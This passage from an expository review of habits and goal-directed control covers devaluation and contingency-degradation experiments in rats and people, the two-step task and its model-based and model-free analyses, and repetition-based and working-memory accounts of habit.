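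*Learning, Reward, and Decision Making*, by O’Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli, describes a 1991 experiment by Bernard Balleine and Dickinson in which an animal learns two actions, such as pressing a lever and pulling a chain, each for a different food. After the experimenter devalues one food, a goal-directed animal should favour the action that brings the other. To do this, it has to know which food each action brings, which an ordinary action value does not record. A general loss of appetite would not explain such a selective change.

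In 1982, Adams found that rats with more extensive training did not press less after devaluation. In the typical version of the experiment that Drummond and Niv describe, rats are still sensitive to devaluation after four daily sessions. After fifteen, which researchers call "overtraining", they have formed a habit, meaning behaviour that persists when its outcome is no longer wanted.

The number of repetitions can't be the only cause of habits, because overtraining doesn't always produce them, even in rats. Drummond and Niv report that animals stay goal-directed for longer when they choose between two levers that bring different foods, such as cherry- and banana-flavoured pellets. Garr and Delamater found in 2019 that rats performing a sequence of different actions remained goal-directed after 60 days of training. The pattern of reward also matters. De Wit and colleagues note that animals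 become less sensitive to devaluation when rewards become available after a period of time than when they depend on the number of presses.

### Changing what an action leads to

Instead of changing the worth of the food, an experimenter can change whether pressing makes any difference to getting it. This is contingency degradation. In a typical version, a rat that has learned to press for pellets begins to receive free pellets as well. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, use the standard measure of contingency:

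ΔP = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action)

In training, pressing the key brought a reward 60% of the time and not pressing never brought one, so ΔP was 0.6. In the test, pressing still brought a reward 60% of the time, but not pressing brought one 90% of the time, so ΔP was −0.3 and participants did better by not pressing.

Unlike in a devaluation test, the agent still receives rewards during this test, so a model-free learner can learn from them. Researchers have often treated the two tests as interchangeable because habits are supposed to survive both, but this difference matters when comparing planning with stored values. Suppose a learner that looks only at the next reward has stored values of 0.6 for pressing and 0 for waiting, with a step size of 0.1. In Molinero and colleagues' test, the value of waiting would on average pass 0.6 after 11 seconds spent waiting. As long as the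 learner sometimes tries waiting, it should soon stop pressing.

Pauli and colleagues regard the persistence of habits under contingency degradation as a problem for the standard model-free account. Free food often arrives while a rat is grooming or rearing, which should raise the values of those actions until they compete with pressing. Omission training, where the rat gets food only if it doesn't press, poses a similar problem. Each unrewarded press should produce a negative prediction error and quickly reduce pressing, yet habitual pressing persists here too. Pauli and colleagues suggest that the step size could shrink during long, stable training, or that repetition could strengthen an action regardless of its value.

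The two tests also seem to depend on different parts of the brain. Molinero and colleagues cite studies in which damage to hippocampal structures made rats insensitive to contingency degradation but left them sensitive to devaluation. The same rat can therefore look habitual when tested with contingency degradation and goal-directed when tested with devaluation.

### Damage to two brain circuits

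Studies of brain damage suggest that goal-directed and habitual pressing depend on different circuits. Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau (2003) studied rats after moderate training. Rats that had sham surgery, which leaves the brain undamaged, pressed less for devalued food, but rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, an area at the front of the brain, did not.

Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and Balleine (2004) found the opposite pattern after extensive training. Sham-operated rats kept pressing for the devalued food, while rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum pressed less. Drummond and Niv add that blocking dopamine transmission to this area during training had a similar effect.

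A general impairment could explain why damage made rats less flexible in the first study, but not why it made them more flexible in the second. The second study also suggests that long practice alone does not erase a rat's knowledge of what the lever brings, because the rats with striatal damage had practised just as much and still used that knowledge.

These studies are strong evidence for two separable forms of control, but much weaker evidence about what each circuit computes. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum could remove stored action values, but it could just as well remove a tendency to press that has no value attached. Pauli and colleagues report evidence that the infralimbic cortex, another frontal area, represents action values and helps habits prevail after overtraining. Here too, showing that an area helps produce habits is not enough to show how those habits work.

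### Choosing the more certain estimate

If the brain has both a planner and a store of action values, something has to determine which one controls each choice. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that each system estimates the value of an action and how uncertain that estimate is, and that the brain follows the system with less uncertainty. Drummond and Niv also describe a version in which the brain averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one.

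The uncertainty here is about the average reward, not the randomness of a single result. A person who knows that a coin is fair can't predict the next toss but has no doubt about the odds. If the coin is unfamiliar, the person is also uncertain about the odds, and more tosses will reduce that uncertainty.

Model-free values become more precise with practice, as an average does with a larger sample. A planner can make good use of a little experience, but its errors build up as it looks further ahead, and practice does not remove all of them. With enough training, the model-free estimate can therefore become more certain than the planner's.

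A simplified calculation shows how the switch could happen. Suppose the typical error of a stored value is 4/√n after n experiences, and the planner's is 0.5 × √d when it looks d steps ahead. For an action one step from food, the planner's error is 0.5, and the stored value is less precise until its error falls to the same level at the 64th experience. For an action two steps from food, the planner's error is about 0.71, and the stored value's error falls to that level after 32 experiences.

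Between 32 and 64 experiences, then, an animal should choose the first action in the sequence by habit and plan the second. Balleine and colleagues (2005) found a pattern like this in rats that had to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. The rats were hungry during training and full during the test, when they received no food. They kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less.

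The proposal may also explain why habits form later when a rat has two levers that deliver different foods, since the rat divides its practice between them and has less experience of each action. Drummond and Niv suggest another possibility, that a rat may rely on planning to choose between two actions whose stored values are nearly equal.

Findings like these led Daw and colleagues to their proposal, so they can't independently confirm it. Other theories can also explain a shift between systems. Pauli and colleagues list proposals in which the brain compares the systems' reliability, weighs their benefits against their drawbacks, or monitors whether rewards arrive at the expected rate. O'Doherty and colleagues point to speed. A predator stalking its prey may have time to plan, but an animal that needs to flee may not, however accurate its plan would be.

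### Does practice make people inflexible?

The prediction that long training leads to habits has been hard to confirm in people. Elizabeth Tricomi, Balleine and John O'Doherty reported confirming it in 2009. Their participants pressed keys for two snacks, with a different abstract picture on the screen for each. Sixteen people trained for one day and fifteen for three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant and went back to the keys, which no longer delivered food. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

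de Wit and colleagues tried to produce the same effect in five experiments between 2011 and 2016. The last two were close copies of Tricomi and colleagues' study, apart from taking place outside a brain scanner.

| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training | How the outcome changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected one electrode |
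| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal | Instructions announced that some coins now cost points |
| Press a key for M&Ms or corn chips | 64 | One day, about 1,900 presses | Three days, about 8,600 presses | Participants ate their fill of one snack |
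| Press a key for M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | One day, 16 blocks | Three days, 96 blocks | Participants ate their fill of one snack |

None of the five experiments showed that longer training made behaviour more habitual. In the shock experiment, avoidance responses fell by 74% on average for the disconnected electrode and by 2% for the other, and the difference between the training groups was not statistically significant. The noise experiment came closest to an effect, but the people with the most training were, if anything, more flexible than those with an intermediate amount.

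The first snack experiment gives the clearest comparison with Tricomi and colleagues. After one day of training, participants pressed 0.24 times per second less for the devalued snack and 0.42 more for the other. Those trained for three days had more than four times as much practice and adjusted at least as well, pressing 0.40 less for the devalued snack and 0.44 more for the other. The experiments were also larger than the original study, whose reported effect was large enough that 16 people should usually have been enough to detect it.

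Later attempts have had the same result. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them, a multi-site study by Pool and colleagues and a study by Gera and colleagues. Gera and colleagues put participants in a scanner, in case the stress of scanning had encouraged habits in the original study. In both studies, people adjusted about equally after short and long training. Molinero and colleagues also found no effect of overtraining in three experiments with contingency degradation. In the first, 50 people practised one response in four times as many blocks as another. They pressed in about 90% of the available seconds during training and under 40% during the test, with almost no difference between the two responses.

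Researchers disagree about the reason. Pool and colleagues, and later Gera and colleagues, found that most participants in both groups hardly adjusted, and suggested that people had already formed habits on the first day, so further training would add little. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think many of these people still wanted the snack. Participants might also have pressed because they were bored, or to save food for later, since they knew they would not have to eat their winnings immediately.

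To test their explanation, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money and turned one of the rewards into a loss. Of the 107 participants, 71 clearly adjusted their behaviour (31 of the 55 with one day of training and 40 of the 52 with three days). People who still liked the devalued outcome adjusted less. The researchers found the same pattern when they reanalysed the two earlier studies, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.28, compared with 0.32 in their own data.

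These figures make it hard to conclude that everyone who kept pressing did so out of habit. But the correlations are modest, so incomplete devaluation probably explains only some of the continued pressing. The switch to money also changed more than the strength of devaluation. An explicit loss may have encouraged people to think about each press, which could have hidden existing habits.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues favour the view that people form habits but can usually override them. They cite experiments in which the same participants responded habitually when they had to answer very quickly and flexibly when they had more time. But time pressure doesn't always produce an effect of overtraining. In De Wit and colleagues' coin task, each picture appeared for only one second, and people still responded about equally well to signals they had seen 32 times and 160 times.

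Uncertainty-based arbitration could explain these failures. In most of the human tasks, the outcome depends on a single press, so planning is easy and the planner's estimates may remain the more certain ones for thousands of trials. But this explanation makes the theory hard to test unless researchers can measure the planner's uncertainty separately. The rat experiments are reasonable evidence that practice can produce habits, but the human results do not support a general rule that more practice makes a simple action less flexible.

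### New rewards and new routes

Lever-pressing experiments can't easily distinguish a planner from an agent with a successor representation, since both can combine a known outcome with its new value. In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017), Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested the difference in people. Participants first learned sequences of states that led to different rewards. They then started partway along the sequences and discovered either that the final rewards had changed or that the middle states now led to different endings. Finally, they judged the original starting points without having travelled from them again.

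Working out the right answer takes the same steps in both conditions. Suppose start A leads through a red room to a large prize, and start B leads through a blue room to a small one. B becomes the better start if the two prizes change places, or if the passages cross so that the red room leads to the small prize and the blue room to the large one. As in the rat's maze, a planner would switch to B in both cases, while an agent with a successor representation would switch only when the prizes changed places.

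Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted to changes in both rewards and routes, but adjusted better to changed rewards. This result doesn't fit a pure successor representation, which wouldn't adjust to changed routes, or planning that is equally accurate in both conditions. People might combine a successor representation with some planning, or use replay to correct part of what they had stored before the test. The difference could also arise if people plan but find new connections harder to learn than new rewards, so the case for a successor representation depends on participants having learned both changes equally well.

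### What persistence leaves open

A person or animal may keep responding after a successful devaluation because goal-directed control is weak rather than because the habit is strong. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding for devalued outcomes, which some researchers have attributed to unusually strong habits. De Wit and colleagues favour a failure of goal-directed control, partly because the amount of practice, which should build habits, does not seem to affect the results of these tests.

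A genuine habit doesn't have to involve a stored value either. A rat might store only a tendency to press when it sees the lever, with no forecast of reward. Reward can build such a tendency, as it did in the REINFORCE rat without a baseline, and the tendency then survives when the cheese becomes worthless. Repetition could also strengthen an action without reward. Devaluing the pellets away from the lever would leave any of these tendencies unchanged, as it would a stored action value, so we can't tell from persistent pressing which one the rat has.

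A rat that stops pressing could have used replay to lower the stored value of pressing before it returned to the lever, as the Dyna rat did. So stopping doesn't show that the rat is planning at that moment either.

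## The two-step task in humans

A devaluation experiment usually gives researchers only one test of each participant, because the food loses its value only once. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task whose outcomes keep changing in value, so nearly every choice is a small revaluation test. The task became the standard way to measure planning in people, although researchers still disagree about what it measures.

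### One trial, two predictions

Each trial has two stages. On the first screen, the participant picks one of two symbols, here a circle and a square (the original task used Tibetan characters). The circle leads to a pink screen 70% of the time (a "common" transition) and to a blue screen 30% of the time (a "rare" one). The square has the reverse probabilities. Each coloured screen shows two more symbols, and the participant picks one and either wins a coin or gets nothing.

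The transition odds stay fixed, but the chance of winning with each of the four second-stage symbols drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants have to keep learning. Daw and colleagues told participants all this beforehand, except which first symbol usually led to which screen.

Suppose a participant picks the circle, lands on the blue screen through a rare transition, and wins. If she is a model-free learner, the win raises the value of the circle, so she tends to pick it again. If she is a planner, the win raises the value of the symbol she chose on the blue screen. To get back there, she tends to switch to the square, which leads to the blue screen 70% of the time.

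Suppose she values the better symbol on each screen at 0.6 and the worse one at 0.3, and has a step size of 0.5. Winning with the better blue symbol raises its value to 0.8. For the planner, the circle is now worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.66, and the square is worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74. The model-free learner updates the value of her first choice from the final outcome, as the Monte Carlo rat did, so the circle rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and the square stays at 0.6.

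People don't always choose the option they value most, so the analysis turns values into probabilities:

P(circle) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[Q(circle) − Q(square)]))

The larger β (beta) is, the more consistently the person picks the option with the higher value. Daw and colleagues' median estimate of β for the first choice was about 5. With β = 5, the planner picks the circle again 40% of the time and the model-free learner 73% of the time. Researchers call these percentages stay probabilities.

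A participant might also use both methods. The mixed model that Daw and colleagues fitted to their data computes both sets of values and takes a weighted average:

Q(a) = w × Q_planned(a) + (1 − w) × Q_model-free(a)

The weight w is 1 for a pure planner and 0 for a pure model-free learner. In the example, the stay probabilities after each kind of trial are:

| Previous trial | Model-free (w = 0) | Planner (w = 1) | Mixture (w = 0.39) |
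|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | 73% | 60% | 68% |
| Rare transition, win | 73% | 40% | 61% |
| Common transition, no win | 18% | 35% | 24% |
| Rare transition, no win | 18% | 65% | 34% |

A model-free learner is more likely to repeat its first-stage choice after a win, whether the transition was common or rare. For a planner, a win after a rare transition has the opposite effect and makes switching more likely, so its choices show an interaction between reward and transition. A learner that mixes the two strategies shows both an overall effect of reward and this interaction.

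### The original result

Daw and colleagues tested 17 adults in a brain scanner, with 201 trials each. As a group, the participants showed both patterns. They were more likely to repeat a first choice that had led to a win, and this effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. They also tended to repeat their previous choice whatever had happened. The median w was 0.39, and half the estimates were between 0.29 and 0.59.

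The evidence that each person mixed the two methods was weaker. The reward effect was clear in 14 participants and the interaction in 10, but only 7 clearly showed both. Each participant completed about 200 trials, which may have been too few to detect both methods in everyone who used them.

The model averages planned and stored values on every trial, so a weight of 0.39 doesn't mean that someone plans on 39% of trials. But a person who planned on some trials and used stored values on others could get a similar estimate.

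A participant who produces the planner's pattern is using the transition probabilities, but she may not be looking ahead when she chooses. An agent with a successor representation would produce the same pattern, because the transition probabilities never change. So would a Dyna agent that replayed experience between trials.

### Model-free learners that look like planners

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, found more ways to produce the planner's pattern, including some that don't use the transition odds. They mostly studied a simplified task with one symbol on each coloured screen. Common transitions happened 80% of the time. One screen gave a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these rates swapped every 50 trials.

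In this version, even an ordinary model-free learner showed an interaction between reward and transition, which arose from the action values it had before the trial began. When those values strongly favour one symbol, the learner usually picks the correct one and will probably pick it again next time, regardless of this trial's result. When the values are nearly equal, it makes more mistakes and is less likely to repeat its choice.

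A common transition and a win follow 64% of correct first choices (0.8 × 0.8) and 16% of incorrect ones. A rare transition and a win follow 4% of correct choices and 16% of incorrect ones. Wins after rare transitions therefore come disproportionately from trials on which the learner only weakly preferred its choice. The learner repeats its first choice less often after these wins than after wins that follow common transitions, even though the transition did not affect what it learned.

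Akam and colleagues showed that analysts can remove this false signal by adding a term for whether the previous choice was correct. The transitions and payouts in the original task are so noisy that the problem is tiny there, so Akam and colleagues didn't think it cast doubt on the published human results.

A more sophisticated model-free learner is harder to distinguish from a planner. It treats the previous trial's result as a cue and learns separate values for the circle and the square in each of four situations. It learns to pick the circle after a win on pink or a loss on blue, and the square after a win on blue or a loss on pink. After the circle leads to a rare win on blue, it therefore picks the square, as a planner would. It works like the commuter who has stored a separate value for "at the office, bridge reported shut". An analyst can still identify it by looking at trials before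 the previous one, which affect a planner's values but not this learner's choice.

Akam and colleagues' most convincing imitation of a planner is an agent that keeps a running estimate of which screen is better. If it starts at 50% for each screen, a win on pink raises the probability that pink is better to 80%. Allowing for a 1-in-50 chance that the screens have just swapped lowers this to about 79%. The agent then follows a fixed rule, such as "if pink is probably better, pick the circle". Its choices looked very much like a planner's, even over many trials. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting a model of each to simulated sessions of 10,000 trials, but real experiments produce far less data.

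This agent has some information about how the world works, so calling it model-free is debatable. But it doesn't predict where the circle will take it.

Akam and colleagues doubt that such strategies explain most of the human results. Someone would have to experience many reversals to discover the rules, but a typical participant is told how the task works and then does only about 200 trials. The objection is more serious for animals, which train for much longer before researchers record anything.

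### Planners that look model-free

Planning can also be mistaken for model-free learning. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue that many apparently model-free choices are made by people planning with a wrong idea of the task.

*Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* began as a study of habits. The researchers unexpectedly found that rewards sometimes made people less likely to repeat a choice, in a way that neither planning ahead nor learning action values from past rewards could explain. They concluded that the participants had misunderstood the task, and rewrote the instructions as a story.

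In one version, the participant is a musician who travels by magic carpet to one of two mountains and plays the flute for genies, who may pay a gold coin if they are in the mood for music. Another version uses spaceships. Both stories give a reason for the rare transitions but keep the odds of the original task.

A 2018 poster by Feher da Silva and Hare reports early results for 45 people, in groups of 21 and 24. The median w was 0.76 with the carpet story and 0.79 with the spaceship story, about twice the original figure. In both groups, the interaction between reward and transition was 5.9 times as large as in about 200 online participants from Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* The online participants had a median w of 0.27.

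The groups in that comparison differed in more than their instructions. Kool and colleagues' participants had also heard a story, about spaceships and aliens, so a story alone is apparently not enough. The explanation of the rare transitions could account for the difference, but so could other differences between the experiments.

Feher da Silva and Hare also simulated planners with mistaken beliefs. One wrongly believed that a particular first symbol halved the chance of winning on the next screen. Another learned more from results after common transitions (a step size of 0.8) than after rare ones (0.2), as someone might if they dismissed rare transitions as flukes. The standard analysis misclassified both as mixtures.

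With the two step sizes from the earlier example, the planner stays 65% of the time after a common win, 46% after a rare win, 35% after a common loss and 56% after a rare loss. Averaged over the two kinds of transition, it stays 56% of the time after a win and 46% after a loss, whereas a planner with equal step sizes would average 50% in both cases. This planner has no stored value for the circle or the square, so the difference only looks like model-free learning.

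The spaceship group could be used to test the idea because its members saw several first screens that looked different but meant the same thing. A simple model-free learner that won after one screen would learn nothing about the others. The small reward effect that remained in this group was about as large when the screen changed as when it didn't, so Feher da Silva and Hare attribute it to a mistaken model of the task. A model-free learner could also have produced this result by recognising that the screens were equivalent and storing one value for all of them, but only if it understood the instructions.

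### How much do instructions explain?

Researchers in Madrid gave the magic carpet version to 59 students, with a preregistered analysis. They used the same improved instructions but again found a mixture of both strategies. The students' average w was about 0.25 lower than in Feher da Silva and Hare's carpet group (95% interval 0.09 to 0.41), and the interaction was weaker too. Only 6 of the 59 failed a question about how the task worked, and excluding them didn't change the result.

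This makes it unlikely that better instructions reliably turn people into pure planners. It doesn't rule out mistaken models of the task, because a participant could answer every question correctly and still suspect that one symbol was unlucky or pay less attention to rare transitions.

The same researchers tested another 59 students with each symbol in a fixed position on the screen, so that the same choice always needed the same key press. Reward had a larger overall effect in this group, as the researchers would expect if it strengthened particular movements. But the difference was only just significant on a one-tailed test, and w was almost the same in both groups.

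Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) tested people on a variant of the task before explaining its structure. Participants' choices were mostly model-free at first, and only a minority began to plan through experience alone. Planning increased strongly once the researchers explained how the task worked. All of these experiments fit the view that people plan much more when they understand the structure. Researchers disagree about whether any model-free influence remains in someone who understands the task perfectly.

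The remaining effect of reward does not appear to grow with practice, as it should if it reflected habit. Economides and colleagues found in 2015 that extended training on the task led to more planning. *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* found that training had little effect on that balance. In 2015, Gillan and colleagues found that people's model-free scores on the two-step task did not correlate with how much they kept responding for a devalued outcome. A low w is therefore poor evidence that someone has strong habits. It may not indicate stored action values either, because planning whole sequences of actions can also produce the model-free pattern.

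### Why planning barely pays

Another weakness of the original task is that participants gain almost nothing by planning. When Akam and colleagues adjusted each kind of simulated agent to win as often as possible, the model-free learner won on 55.8% of trials and the planner on 55.7%. Neither did significantly better than an agent that picked its first symbol at random and learned only which symbols to pick on the coloured screens.

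A rough calculation shows why. On average, the best symbol on the pink screen and the best on the blue screen differ by only about 13 percentage points in their chance of winning. Someone who always knew which screen was better would reach it 70% of the time, while someone choosing at random would reach it 50% of the time. That 20-point difference is worth 0.2 × 0.13 = 0.026 wins per trial, or about five extra coins in a session of 201 trials. Daw and colleagues paid participants 20 pence for each coin, so always knowing the better screen would have earned them about an extra pound.

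Kool and colleagues identified five features that keep the gain small, and changed all of them:

| Original task | Why planning gains little | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning range from 25% to 75% | Any two symbols differ by only about 17 points on average | Use the full range of payouts |
| Chances drift very slowly | Model-free values have time to catch up | Make the payouts drift faster |
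| 30% of transitions are rare | A planner often ends up on the wrong screen | Make each first choice always lead to the same place |
| Each second screen has two symbols | Both screens often have a good one | Offer one option in each place |
| Each trial gives a coin or nothing | One result says little about the odds | Pay points equal to the option's current worth |

In simulations, each of these five changes made little difference on its own, but together they made the relationship between planning and reward about 230 times as strong.

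The new task has no rare transitions, so it tests for planning differently. Each trial starts with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other to a purple one. Suppose a participant flies to the red planet with a ship from one pair and earns 5 points, then sees the other pair on the next trial. A planner knows which of these ships also goes to the red planet and picks it. A model-free learner stores separate values for these ships, and the 5 points did not change them.

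Over many trials, a model-free learner may come to prefer the red-planet ship in both pairs if that planet keeps giving high rewards. Comparing only consecutive trials can therefore mislead, so researchers have to fit the mixed model to the whole sequence of choices. When Kool and colleagues fitted it to the choices of simulated agents, the estimated w correlated at 0.68 with the true w. That is good enough to compare large groups, but it leaves a lot of error in any individual's score.

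They then recruited 406 people online, gave each task to about half of them, and analysed the data from 381. The median w was 0.48 in the new task and 0.27 in the original. In the new task, people with a higher w earned more (a correlation of 0.55). In the original, the correlation was 0.10 and not statistically significant.

The individual data from the original version were again less decisive than the group results. The mixed model scored better on one standard measure of model fit, but a purely model-free model scored better on another, which penalises extra parameters more heavily. Kool and colleagues kept the mixed model partly because earlier studies had supported it.

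### Learning when to plan

Kool and colleagues' result suggests that people plan more when planning earns them more reward. On this view, a person weighs the extra reward from planning against the time and effort it takes. By contrast, Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain follows whichever estimate is more certain. Planning could give the more certain estimate and still not be worth the effort. In the original task, knowing the better screen was worth about half a penny per choice, so even a small dislike of mental effort would have been enough reason not to plan.

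Several findings fit this account. Kool and colleagues cite experiments in which people plan less when they do a second task at the same time or are under stress, and others in which people with a larger working memory plan more. They also note that researchers have rarely managed to increase planning in the original task, which makes sense if participants have little to gain from planning.

However, the two groups in their experiment did tasks that differed in many ways. Predictable transitions may have made planning easier, and the chance of losing points may have made people more careful. Kool and colleagues acknowledge that either could have raised w without anyone comparing costs and benefits.

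Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, asked more directly whether people can learn to adjust their strategy to the demands of the environment. They also used a task with two possible starting points and two second-stage states whose rewards drifted, so participants could benefit from applying what they learned from one starting point to the other. They conclude that the environment's demands guide how people balance planning and model-free choice. This supports the idea that w partly depends on the situation, so a single score from one task is a doubtful measure of a person's general tendency to plan.

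Kool and colleagues raise the possibility that people who adjust to demand store a value for each strategy. These people would learn from reward that planning tends to work in one setting and not in another, much as they learn the value of an action. The decision to plan would then itself be model-free, and they would not need to estimate the benefit of planning before each choice.

### Using a model to assign credit

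The mixed model treats planning and model-free learning as separate processes that combine only when a person makes a choice. In *Retrospective model-based inference guides model-free credit assignment*, Moran, Keramati and colleagues (2019) found evidence that the two already interact when people learn from an outcome.

In one study, participants chose between lotteries without knowing exactly which one they were getting, but information they received after the outcome let them work out which lottery had produced it. A simple model-free learner could not use that information, because it does not know which lottery leads to what. Participants did use it, and mainly raised or lowered the value of the lottery they inferred was responsible.

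These people used a model to reason about the past and stored the result as a value, which they could later use without repeating the reasoning. In a related experiment, participants learned less from the outcome they could see when they had to infer the identity of a hidden state than when both states were visible, which suggests that this kind of inference interferes with learning.

Daw and colleagues had suggested a similar arrangement in 2011, in which errors in a planner's predictions train the model-free system. Like a Dyna agent, the person could later repeat the planner's choices without planning again.

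## Whether simple choices use stored values at all

Researchers who fit the mixed model to data from the two-step task attribute any effect of reward that planning can't explain to stored action values. But the commuter might turn towards the bridge only because she has turned that way many times before, or because she remembers that yesterday's trip went well. She wouldn't need a running estimate of how long the route takes in either case.

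### Habits that grow by repetition

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, propose that an action becomes more habitual each time an animal performs it, whatever follows. Each action in each state has a habit strength H(s,a), which changes by

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α [c − H(s,a)]

Here c is 1 for the action the animal has just taken and 0 for the other available actions. The rule looks like Q-learning, but it contains no reward and no value of the next state. Q estimates how much reward will follow an action, while H only tracks how often the animal has recently taken it.

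Suppose a rat's habit of pressing a lever starts at 0 and the step size α is 0.1. After ten presses in a row, its strength is about 0.65. The experimenter then devalues the pellets and stops delivering them. The first unrewarded press would lower a Q-learner's value for pressing from 10 to 9, but it raises the habit strength to about 0.69.

The idea that people tend to repeat earlier actions regardless of reward is older than reinforcement learning. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* points out that Thorndike stated it as his "law of exercise". This law is much less well known than his law of effect.

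Repetition could explain why habitual pressing persists despite free food and omission training, a result Pauli and colleagues found hard to reconcile with stored values. If habits depend only on repetition, free food that arrives while a rat is grooming doesn't strengthen grooming, and an unrewarded press still strengthens pressing. Miller and colleagues report that their model also reproduces insensitivity to devaluation and the effect of reward schedules on how fast habits form. The model also offers a reason why people tend to repeat their last choice whatever its result, as Daw and colleagues found in the two-step task.

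However, a rat that had only this rule would keep repeating whatever it happened to do first, so something else has to select good actions while the habit forms. In Miller and colleagues' account, goal-directed control does this.

The human evidence on whether repetition strengthens habits is mixed. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, varied how often people made a response separately from how much it was worth. Responses made more often in training became stronger habits, and these habits had little relation to value-based measures of habit. However, *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* found that more repetition did not make people more likely to respond for an outcome that had lost its value, although participants said their responses felt more automatic. Both results could be right if repetition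 adds a small bias, enough to tip a choice between similar options but too weak to make someone pursue an outcome they no longer want.

### Learning more than memory can hold

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, asked how much of the learning in simple tasks is value learning after accounting for working memory, the small store of information that a person can actively keep in mind. She analysed seven data sets with 594 participants, including children and people with schizophrenia.

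In six of the data sets, participants saw one picture at a time and had to learn which of three keys was correct for it. The feedback was always truthful, and each picture appeared 10 to 15 times in a block. Blocks had two to six pictures, although the largest data set stopped at five. People learned almost perfectly with two or three pictures but improved gradually when there were more. An ordinary value learner would learn each picture equally fast no matter how many others there were, so the slowdown suggests people were relying on a memory with limited capacity.

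Earlier analyses had combined working memory with a slower value learner, which contributed more to choices as the number of pictures grew. Collins tested this by examining errors. Suppose the middle key is correct for a picture of a cat, and a participant has already pressed the left-hand key twice and the right-hand key once. If she has learned from these errors and now makes another, she is more likely to press the right-hand key. In general, people's errors should more often be on the wrong key they have tried less.

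That was true when there were few pictures. With six pictures, it was no longer detectable in four of the five data sets that included that many. In two data sets, the errors people made late, when there were many pictures, even tended to be the ones they had already made more often.

Collins found that even models whose value learner ignores errors completely predicted that people would avoid past errors more than they did. This is because working memory still guides some choices when there are six pictures, and it steers people away from keys that have just failed. To cancel this effect, the slow process would have to push people towards repeating their errors.

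She gave the slow process this update rule:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α [u − H(s,a)]

After a correct response, u is 1. After an error, u can be anything from 0 to 1. If it is 0, the process is an ordinary value learner. If it is 1, pressing a wrong key strengthens it, as pressing a correct key does, although the step size may be smaller after errors. With a starting strength of one third and a step size of 0.1, one wrong press would lower the key's strength to 0.30 if u is 0 and raise it to 0.40 if u is 1.

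Setting u to 1 after errors gave the best fit in all six data sets. This model had seven free parameters, the same number as one of the two best value-learning models, so greater flexibility doesn't explain its better fit. Its slow process is similar to the habit process in Miller and colleagues' model, because it strengthens the link between a picture and a key whatever the result.

### How memory and habit imitate value learning

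On its own, this slow process performs at chance. It becomes useful because memory supplies it with good choices to repeat.

Suppose a person chooses repeatedly between option A, which pays a coin 80% of the time, and option B, which pays one 20% of the time. She remembers only the last result from each option, picks the one whose last result was better, and guesses if they are equal. Over a long session, she picks A on 80% of trials. If a habit forms in the background by Miller and colleagues' rule, its average strength approaches 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. These are also the options' action values, although she has never averaged any rewards. The match is exact whenever the two chances of winning add up to 100%.

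In Collins's simulations of a similar task, the habit process also influenced choices, and it learned a policy much like a value learner's even when memory had only half the weight. Tasks with two options can therefore hide the difference between a habit process and a value learner. In her picture task, each picture had two wrong keys, so she could distinguish them by checking whether people avoided the key that had failed more often.

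One objection is that perfectly reliable feedback gives people no reason to average rewards over many trials. The seventh data set partly addresses this, because its 34 participants received misleading feedback on 8% or 23% of trials, depending on the block. The best-fitting model again combined memory with a habit of repeating earlier choices regardless of their outcome.

Collins does not rule out value learning. A model with all three processes fitted her data worse but could still reproduce the pattern of errors, so she could have missed a small contribution from value learning. In both versions of the task, people saw the result of each response immediately, so the experiments can't show whether people store values for actions whose rewards come several steps later, as in the rat's maze.

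### What a running average leaves out

In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) studied the question without choosing a rival theory in advance. They recruited people online for a task with four options, each worth between 1 and 100 points, and the payouts drifted over 150 trials. The final data set included about 618,000 choices from 862 people.

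The researchers first compared many versions of Q-learning. The best version let the values of unchosen options fade and included a tendency to repeat or switch choices regardless of reward. The researchers then trained a recurrent neural network to predict people's choices. This kind of network carries information forward from trial to trial in a form that it learns. It predicted the choices of participants it had not seen much better than the best Q-learning model did, but it did not readily explain how people chose.

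To find out what Q-learning was missing, Eckstein and colleagues replaced its parts with small neural networks, removing one restriction at a time. The first replacement could learn any update rule but, like Q-learning, received only an option's old value and the latest reward. Later versions received more information.

| Model | Information used to update an option's value | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
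| Best version of Q-learning | Its old value and the latest reward | 60.6% |
| Learned update rule | The same | 60.8% |
| Learned rule with context | Also the values of the other options | 65.4% |
| Learned rule with memory | The latest reward and a separate memory of past rewards | 68.3% |
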